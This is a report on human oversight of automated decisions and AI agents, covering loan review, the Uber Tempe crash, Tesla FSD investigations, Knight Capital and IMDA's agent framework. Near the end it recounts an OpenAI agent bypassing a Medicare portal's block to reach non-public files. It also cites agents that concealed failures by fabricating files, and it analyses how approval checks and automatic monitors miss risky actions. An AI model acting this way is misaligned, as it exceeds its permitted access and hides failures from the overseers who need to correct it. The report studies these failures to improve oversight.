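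Reasons also help the people affected. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna's first letter said only that it was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the ground that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That reason gave him much more to argue against, because he would have needed a test to document a deficiency. An independent reviewer later decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

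The notes can also reveal faults that no single officer would notice. If twelve officers each correct one misread income in the same week, none of them has much reason to suspect the software, but someone who reads all twelve notes does. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a separate layer of oversight, in which developers look at results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. The lender has to assign someone to read the notes, or the officers' reasons will go unread in the logs.

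### Sending only some cases to reviewers

A lender that can't afford 16 reviewers can use referral, sending officers only the applications about which the model is least certain. Suppose that the 4,000 least certain applications contain 600 of the 1,000 errors. Four reviewers would then have 7.8 minutes for each, instead of 1.6. They would also find an error in about one file in seven instead of one in 20, which should help them stay alert. The other 400 errors would pass unseen, because no officer would open the remaining 16,000 files. (This division of the errors has no connection with the earlier one into 600 wrongful refusals and 400 wrongful approvals. Both kinds could occur in either group.)

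Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how accurately officers work at each speed. The table assumes that they catch 70% of the errors in the recommendations they review when they have at least six minutes for each, and 40% when they have 1.6 minutes. It also assumes that they wrongly change 5% of correct recommendations in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Minutes per case | Errors that officers see | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
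|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 reviewers, all cases | 6.2 | 1,000 | 700 | 950 | 1,250 |
| 4 reviewers, all cases | 1.6 | 1,000 | 400 | 950 | 1,550 |
| 4 reviewers, 4,000 referred cases | 7.8 | 600 | 420 | 170 | 750 |

With these assumptions, the four officers who review referred cases correct slightly more errors than hurried reviewers and wrongly change far fewer correct recommendations. Referral leaves fewer wrong decisions than review by all 16 officers, but this would reverse if officers wrongly changed fewer than about 1.8% of the correct recommendations. The false override rate could also be higher in referred cases, because files that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

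The four reviewers could also handle 5,200 cases at six minutes each. If the extra 1,200 cases contained errors at the same rate as the rest of the unreferred group, they would see 30 more errors. The lender can find a sensible cut-off by sorting past cases into bands by the model's certainty and counting the known errors in each.

Referral is only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. A model that misreads a new type of payslip may be wrong with high confidence about every applicant who submits one, and none of those files would reach an officer. The lender should therefore also refer some cases regardless of the model's confidence. Applicants with no credit history are an obvious group to refer, since the model is wrong about 15% of them. Referring a small random sample of the high-confidence cases would also give the lender some chance of discovering errors like the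 payslip one.

The lender also has to acknowledge that the model decides the other 16,000 applications. These are no longer human-in-the-loop decisions in the ASEAN Guide's sense, and data protection law may treat them as solely automated. A lender that reads the Guide strictly could not use referral for refusals.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden matched the number of radiologists who read each mammogram to its risk, with good results. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the score and the areas the system had marked as suspicious.

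Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings than those in the standard group and found 338 cancers, compared with 262. The share of women called back for a false alarm was 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the standard group.

Detecting more cancers would be a doubtful benefit if most were harmless, so the main test was how many cancers were found between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. *The Lancet* published this result in January 2026. There were 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The true difference could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. This met the trial's target of showing that the AI procedure was no more than 20% worse, but it doesn't prove that the procedure was better.

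The trial supports referral, but its version differed from the lender's because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The AI score determined only whether a second radiologist did too. Swedish screening could cut its reading time so much because it started with two readers per mammogram, whereas the lender's four officers can't give each application even one proper reading. The trial also tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme, and its results can't separate the benefit of reallocating the readers from that of showing them the marked areas.

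### What a small firm can do

Fong worries that safeguards like these will widen the gap between large and small firms. Large firms can spread the cost over more staff and may gain customers from a reputation for safety. She suggests that the safeguards be phased in according to risk and that governments help small firms with temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training.

Her evidence on cost and scarce staff comes mostly from related fields. The costs per employee are for complying with data protection rules, and the unfilled jobs are in privacy and cybersecurity. Reviewing individual decisions calls for a different kind of worker. A small lender may struggle to hire an AI risk specialist, but it presumably already employs someone who can assess a loan.

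The time needed for review also depends more on the number of decisions than on the size of the firm. A small lender with 500 applications a month needs 50 hours to spend six minutes on each, well under half of one reviewer's time. If its model is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes about 25 errors a month, too few to tell quickly whether the model's certainty is a good guide to which decisions are wrong. The lender should probably have an officer decide every application and leave referral to larger lenders.

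The fixed costs are harder for such a firm to bear, because redesigning a screen costs about as much for 500 applications as for 20,000. But some of the measures don't need new software. An officer can read the file and write her decision and reasons in a spreadsheet before she opens the vendor's score, and the owner can read the reasons once a month. Before signing a contract for a system, the firm can ask the vendor whether it can hide the recommendation at first, which inputs it displays and whether it logs overrides, since changes may be expensive later.

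A firm with one reviewer still has nobody to settle disagreements or fill in during illness. It could train a second employee for a few hours a week, or exchange difficult cases with another small lender if applicants' privacy allows it. The ASEAN guide lets companies without the staff for a central committee focus on the risks the committee would have managed, and the same approach suits review. The firm could have a person decide all refusals and large loans before it spends anything on written policies.

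Review is hardest for a small firm with many decisions, such as an online lender with four officers and 20,000 applications. Grants for training wouldn't give it the other 12 reviewers it needs. It can send only the riskiest cases to its officers and accept that nobody reads the rest, use the model for fewer kinds of loan, or take on fewer applicants until it can afford enough reviewers.

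## Supervising automated systems and taking over in time

If the lender lets its model grant and refuse loans while staff watch, the decisions take effect without a person's approval. An officer who is slow to review recommendations only delays the decisions, whereas a supervisor who is slow to react steps in after the refusal has gone out or the money has left the account.

### The time test

A supervisor needs a signal that something is wrong, enough understanding to know what it means, a working way to intervene, and enough time to do so before harm occurs. Gaube and colleagues divide the first two requirements into whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. There must also be an action that would still help in the circumstances.

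Suppose a data fault makes the lender's model read every income as zero, so it refuses everyone. A dashboard that shows only the number of applications processed does not alert the supervisor. If the dashboard shows the share refused, she sees a jump, but she has to open a few files to learn that the model, not the applicants, caused it. She then needs a switch that halts refusals. If only the vendor has one, she may understand the problem and still have to wait for the vendor's help desk.

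She prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

Both times start when the fault begins, so a late signal uses up time just as a slow supervisor does. Delaying the effect of a decision is often the easiest way to pass the test. If the lender sends refusals immediately, the first applicants will get theirs before the supervisor has looked at the dashboard, but holding them until the next morning gives her hours to intervene.

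A driver doesn't have that option. At 60 km/h, a car covers 16.7 metres a second. Suppose the driver needs two seconds to notice that something is wrong, one and a half to understand it, half a second to decide and one second to get her hands and feet into position. The car travels about 83 metres in those five seconds, and firm braking on a dry road adds roughly 20 more. She can therefore stop for an obstacle that comes into view 150 metres ahead, but if she first sees a broken-down lorry at 70 metres, the car hits it before she touches the brake.

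Five seconds is only an assumption. A driver already watching the road may need much less, and one reading a message may need more. A deployer that applies the test should use the time its slower supervisors need on an ordinary day, because about half of takeovers take longer than the average.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

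| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
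| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Starts to steer |

The car detected the pedestrian early enough, but its software ignored her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't recognize that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

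By the time the system recognised the emergency, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. When the alert came, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

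The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that point, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

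The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is less than the five-second takeover above, and was enough only for someone already watching the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, as Uber's rules required.

Uber had trained this operator for three weeks, including on jaywalking pedestrians. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

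The NTSB also found that Uber's poor supervision of its operators had contributed to the crash. The company filmed them but rarely reviewed the videos, and there is no evidence that it had ever checked this operator's. It should have been worried, because its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A second person could also have watched the road and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

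When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. These measures guard against lapses in the operator's attention. The NTSB judged that they began to address the problem, but it had no results to assess.

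### Supervised "full self-driving"

ASEAN's example of human-over-the-loop supervision is a driver who must be able to take over immediately from a car in "full self-driving" mode. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) feature is classed as Level 2 automation, which means the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD since October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before a recall, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026). By then the regulator had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal,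 and was examining six more.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is supposed to warn the driver when poor visibility impairs its cameras. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA found evidence that the system can fail to detect poor visibility, and that some drivers who crashed were not warned in time. In some cases, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Even a driver who notices the fog can't tell that the system has lost track of the vehicle ahead until the car fails to slow down.

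NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million Teslas, over traffic violations such as running red lights. It was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report carried in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

A driver supervising an automated car can see a red light from far away, but she also has to work out whether the car is going to stop. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes gently starts braking about 46 metres before the line, while one that brakes hard can wait until about 20 metres. Between these two points, the driver has 1.6 seconds to realise that the car isn't braking and to brake herself. She could give herself more time by braking whenever she is unsure, but she would then interrupt many stops that the car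 would have made correctly.

These investigations don't show how often supervision fails. NHTSA has not published how often drivers prevented a crash, and calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require the distance driven with FSD on. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that most of the documents on NHTSA's investigation page are redacted or are requests from Tesla for redaction. It can also be unclear at first whether the feature was on. In June 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using automated driving assistance, but TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) gives no independent confirmation.

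The record shows that ASEAN's example is a demanding form of supervision that shouldn't be copied lightly. The word "immediately" doesn't account for the time the driver needs to understand what the car is doing. She also has to stay ready through hours with nothing to do, when people's attention fades.

### When people are too slow

If supervisors can't take over in time, a deployer can limit in advance what the system may do, have it shut down automatically, or design a safe state for it to enter when something fails. People still make the important choices, but before the system runs.

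Uber had already limited its self-driving system to routes it had mapped, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. After the crash, it lowered the maximum speed to 25 mph (40 km/h). If a driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels 56 metres in that time at 25 mph, compared with 101 metres at 45 mph. Its braking distance is also about a third as long.

Uber had also switched off the modified Volvo's built-in emergency braking in autonomous mode, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own system on. Without any response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but an independent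 track test also found that the Volvo could avoid a pedestrian dummy or slow down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo system on.

An even clearer case comes from high-speed trading, where ASEAN considers a human in the loop infeasible. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the fault in an October 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. Incoming orders triggered old code on that server, which kept buying and selling because it didn't register that it had already filled the orders. Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

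An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Knight's main risk monitor had no automatic alarm, so it depended on people watching it, and it didn't display the limits that traders were supposed to respect. When staff tried to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

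The unwanted positions ended up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, which is too fast for a supervisor to react but not for an automatic limit.

Speed doesn't explain the whole loss, though. If someone had stopped the router after five minutes, Knight would have built up roughly a ninth of those positions. The staff had time for that, but they didn't understand the fault and had no prepared procedure for shutting the system down. A firm that trades this quickly therefore needs an automatic limit for the first seconds and a stop button that staff can use before they know the cause. (Knight's software was ordinary trading code and not AI, but the timing would be the same for an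 AI system that places orders.)

Stopping is not always safe. Knight would still have held unwanted shares, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Air traffic controllers can't pause aircraft in flight. Gaube and colleagues note that many control organisations therefore keep a basic backup system that does just enough to land every aircraft as soon as possible. For an automated insulin pump, the safe state might be a return to manual dosing, since a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. The deployer has to identify a safe state for each system and test whether the system can reach that state when some of its parts have failed.

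The lender has an easy safe state because applications can wait in a queue for an officer. Suppose its model normally refuses about 200 of the roughly 670 applications it receives each day. The lender could halt automatic refusals once they reach 300 in a day. If the model read every income as zero, this limit would stop it before half of the day's applications had gone through, even if the supervisor was away. A lower limit would stop the fault sooner, but it would also halt refusals on days with many weak applications, making applicants wait longer unnecessarily. False alarms like these led Uber to suppress braking, so a deployer needs to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate before it relies on an automatic stop.

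### Three layers of oversight

A limit on daily refusals would miss a smaller fault. Suppose 400 of the lender's 20,000 applicants each month are paid weekly, and after an update the model treats their weekly pay as monthly pay and refuses them all. It used to refuse 30% of them, or 120, so the fault adds 280 refusals a month, or about nine a day. That increase would be too small to trigger the limit or for a supervisor to notice in the daily total. Someone who compares refusal rates by pay schedule would see the rate for weekly-paid applicants jump from 30% to 100%.

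Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm. An officer who opens a weekly-paid applicant's file can see the misread payslip and reverse the refusal, but one such file looks like an isolated mistake.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at many cases over days or weeks, and its overseers can retrain the model or change how people use it. An analyst at the lender would find the pattern, but only after some applicants had received their refusals. She would also miss an error that affects one unusual applicant.
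- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws, contracts and internal rules. A compliance officer could find that the vendor had changed the model without the notice its contract requires, or that refused applicants never learned of their right to appeal. Neither problem shows up in a credit file or an error rate.

Automated insulin delivery shows why one layer of oversight can't replace another. A patient who feels shaky can tell that her blood sugar may be too low, even when the sensor reading looks normal. Her doctor can see from weeks of data that her blood sugar rises too high after most meals, and can adjust the settings. But that data may leave out exercise or illness, which the patient knows about.

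The same division helps explain Tempe. The operator was the real-time layer, and she failed. At the systemic level, Uber had the information to fix the software before the crash. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. At the compliance level, Uber had a phone policy and cameras but seldom used the cameras to enforce it. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside without applying for permission, so no state official had examined Uber's plan for inattentive operators.

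The layers also need to pass information to one another, and the officers' written reasons are one way to do this. If the analyst finds the pattern but can't halt the model, the refusals continue. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, writing down each person's duties revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They tried the framework in four fields, but only by describing the oversight on paper, so they don't yet have evidence that adopting it helps organisations prevent harm.

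One person can work in more than one layer. In a small firm, the loan officer who corrects a refusal in the morning might compare a month of refusals in the afternoon. Each task still needs its own time, because an officer who only works through the daily queue will never get to the comparison. Comparing refusals more often also limits the harm. With a monthly check, the fault in the weekly-paid applications could cause 280 extra refusals before she finds it, compared with about 65 with a weekly check.

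## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

Suppose the lender gives its office staff an AI agent that handles correspondence and has no part in loan decisions. An employee tells it to ask applicants for the payslips missing from this week's applications. The agent searches the applications, opens the files, works out what is missing, writes to each applicant and records the date in the customer database. One instruction has led to dozens of actions, and the employee sees only those where the agent stops to ask.

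A loan officer who reviews the credit model judges one recommendation at a time, but an agent's overseer has to follow a chain of actions, where an early mistake can make later actions wrong too. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little stock. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of actions. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a task of 30 actions has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake.

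Someone who checks only the result can miss such a mistake. A reminder may be polite and correctly addressed but about a payslip that the applicant already sent on Monday. The agent's own account may not help either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files, and IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

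Many of the actions are quick, and some cannot be undone. The agent can send 20 letters while the employee reads one, and nobody can call back a letter that contains another applicant's salary.

The employee is both the user and the overseer. The paper by Mitchell and her colleagues centres on this double role. She is supposed to pause the agent whenever something looks wrong, even though she wants the payslips by Friday. The agent's overseer is whoever typed the instruction, whereas the lender can choose and train the officers who review its credit model.

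### Singapore's advice on agents

SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes IMDA's framework as a set of guidelines and says Singapore launched it on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. IMDA updated it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the update added case studies and new practices, including some on automation bias.

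IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch everything agents do at scale, so its advice starts with limits on the agent's powers. An organisation should give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, make it follow a set procedure where one exists, and have a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that people can tell from the logs who is accountable for it. As a rule of thumb, employees shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves.

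IMDA prefers system-enforced limits over instructions in the agent's prompt. If the lender only tells its agent not to change bank details, the agent may misinterpret the instruction or lose track of it. An agent whose account has no access to the bank details can't change them, whatever it plans to do.

The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit the actions later. At the two middle levels, the agent asks before significant steps or only before critical ones. ASEAN's three categories don't correspond directly to these levels, because one task can contain all three. An approval checkpoint puts a person in the loop for a single action, while the actions before and after it run under supervision or with nobody able to stop them in time.

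IMDA suggests checkpoints for human approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as making payments or permanently deleting files. It also suggests that the agent stop when it behaves unusually, such as by opening a database outside its normal work, and that users be able to add their own checkpoints. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For complex work, the reviewer might edit the agent's plan before the agent starts, and for high-risk actions, the reviewer might have to justify the decision in writing.

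To counter automation bias, IMDA recommends training overseers in how agents typically fail, making sure they know the subject well enough to judge the agent's actions, and regularly auditing their approvals. The audits can measure how often overseers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. IMDA also recommends monitoring agents automatically alongside the human checks, and denying an action by default when the overseer can't be reached.

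The organisation remains accountable for what its agents do. In IMDA's example of how to divide the work, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. These duties don't include approving an agent's actions, so the lender would have to assign that duty itself. Its contract with a vendor should also state who is responsible for security and data protection. If the vendor won't reveal enough about how its agent works, IMDA advises considering another product or restricting what the agent can access.

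The update includes the case of Dayos, an automation company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos rated each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that a qualified engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

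These ratings are a useful model for other offices, except that Dayos counts access requests among the fully reversible tickets. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but anyone who used that access will still know what they read. The case reports $121,000 a year in lower licensing costs but not how many mistakes the agent made or how many the audits found.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval, but by default it asks before it edits them, runs a command or contacts a website. Approval for edits lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. The agent explains the effects of complicated commands in plain language. It also asks again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. Lasting approvals spare the user many prompts, but a permanent approval also covers commands that nobody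 has seen yet, so its safety depends on how well the software recognises suspicious ones.

### What people do with approval requests

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and cover users of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of whole plans. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier approval figure of 93%.

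Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so an attentive user might approve nearly as many. The contrast with plans suggests that people engage more when they have something they can judge, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different solution.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. According to Blockchain News, the study found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. User interruptions also rise over that span, from about 5% of turns to 9%.

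Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. That could be sensible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they have become more careful, because a user who has switched approvals off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while one who approves each action can simply refuse.

The figures have other limits. Anthropic points out that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to their taste. The data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early. The data on approvals and interruptions don't show whether the agent was about to do something wrong.

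Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study that measured how often people refuse a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

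The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify asking users for approval less often.

Independent research on code review suggests a similar but smaller effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to software projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, the approval rate for code from human authors fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' submissions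 hadn't become smaller either.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) links the rise to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, which makes better agents a less likely explanation. The pattern held for 65% of reviewers, and the average shift was only a quarter of a standard deviation. Some reviewers may have learned which kinds of submissions they could safely approve.

### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

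Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly attribute this inattention to the design of current agents. Agents produce plans, reasoning and records of their tool use faster than anyone can read them. To judge a single request, users have to keep in mind the goal, the plan, what the agent has already done and what could go wrong next. Current interfaces give them little help, so they rely on shortcuts. In research the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

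Working like this also erodes the skills that checking requires, which the paper describes as "oversight degrades the overseer". This could affect the agents too, because developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If a tired employee approves a fluent but oversimplified plan, her approval counts as evidence that the plan was good. Over time, training could favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that make people think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but have not measured it.

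They want developers to require some effort from users at important moments. An agent could ask the user to record her own view before it shows its recommendation, or ask which assumption her approval rests on. It could also finish a logical unit of work and present the related actions together, leaving routine checks to software. Deployers should schedule breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and not let anyone approve an action they benefit from. This last measure would relieve the lender's employee of her double role but take up a colleague's time.

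The paper also discusses tracking how overseers behave, for example whether they ask for less information as the stakes rise. It warns that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of overseeing well.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The usage data partly support both views. Experienced users interrupt more often, but code reviewers approve more and comment less.

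The paper accepts that better explanations and logs would solve part of the problem, but argues that no interface can cure the exhaustion of a long session or give someone expertise she lacks. It also argues that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances needed for better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Its case for the problem is stronger than its case for the remedies, which it draws from many fields and does not test together on agents.

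### Fewer prompts, tighter permissions

Questions about assumptions take time, so they are only realistic if the user gets few prompts. An employee who gets 150 a day won't reflect on each one. This is the best argument for reducing the number of prompts. The deployer can do this by removing permissions that the agent doesn't need and having software check routine actions, so that people only review the rest.

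In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. A second AI model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

In the study with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check had let through. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 and missed 110, so adding human review would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

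Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

Automatic checks have gaps too. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed risky actions considerably more often than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Tighter permissions are more dependable, because they block an action even if a tired person or a faulty check would have approved it.

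### Placing checkpoints for an office agent

Suppose the lender's correspondence agent takes 400 actions a day for a small team. If staff spent ten seconds approving each one, they would need 67 minutes a day and would soon be approving actions without reading them. The lender can instead sort the actions by whether staff can undo them and by how many people they affect. Before adding a checkpoint, it also asks whether the reviewer could tell a right action from a wrong one.

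| Action | Per day | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an application file | 250 | Nothing changes, but a disclosure is permanent | One applicant | Access only to files the user may see |
| Draft a letter or note | 80 | Yes | Nobody outside the team | None beyond the log |
| Book or move an internal meeting | 33 | Yes | A few colleagues | None beyond the log |
| Send a standard request for a document | 25 | No | One applicant | Fixed text, automatic check of the address, limit of 40 a day |
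| Send a letter in the agent's own words | 8 | No | One applicant | The user approves it |
| Change the bank account for a loan payout | 4 | Not once the money has left | One applicant, possibly a large sum | A colleague approves it |
| Write to all customers | Rare | No | Thousands | No permission |
| Run a script on the customer database | Rare | Perhaps not | Every customer | No permission |

This leaves 12 approvals a day. At three minutes each, they take 36 minutes, about half as long as approving everything, and each decision gets 18 times as much time.

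The approvals work only if the screen shows what the person needs to check the action. For a letter, the employee should see the text next to the applicant's file, so she can notice a wrong name or a promise the lender can't keep. For a new bank account, the colleague needs the customer's request and a phone number that was on file before the request arrived, because a fraudulent request might include a new number too. The colleague also has no stake in finishing the employee's task by Friday.

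A checkpoint for the database script would achieve very little, because an office employee who can't read code can't judge what she is approving. Her approval would make her answerable for the action without making it safer. The lender therefore doesn't give the agent permission to run such scripts and leaves them to its IT staff, who can test them on a copy of the database first.

Sorting actions one by one can miss harmful combinations. Opening two applicants' files is harmless and so is sending a letter, but the agent could put one applicant's salary into a letter to the other. The standard requests therefore have fixed text, and a person reads anything the agent words itself. The daily limit is for cases where the agent gets stuck and keeps sending the same request.

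### The Medicare portal incident

The lender relies on logs for the drafts and meetings because staff can still correct mistakes they find later. In an incident in Australia, an organisation discovered a more serious action only after it had happened.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. When the site blocked some of the information, the agent got around the restriction and accessed both public and non-public files.

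The portal held aggregated statistics rather than patient records, and officials believed the agent had not accessed any personal medical information, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI found the access during a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed its warning to a public tip-off mailbox, where the agency's security team found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

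OpenAI's records made the discovery possible, but the review took place in August, too late to prevent the access in June. For those 84 days, the agency had no warning that its portal had a weakness, which someone with worse intentions could also have found. A faster review would have shortened that period, but it would not have undone the disclosure.

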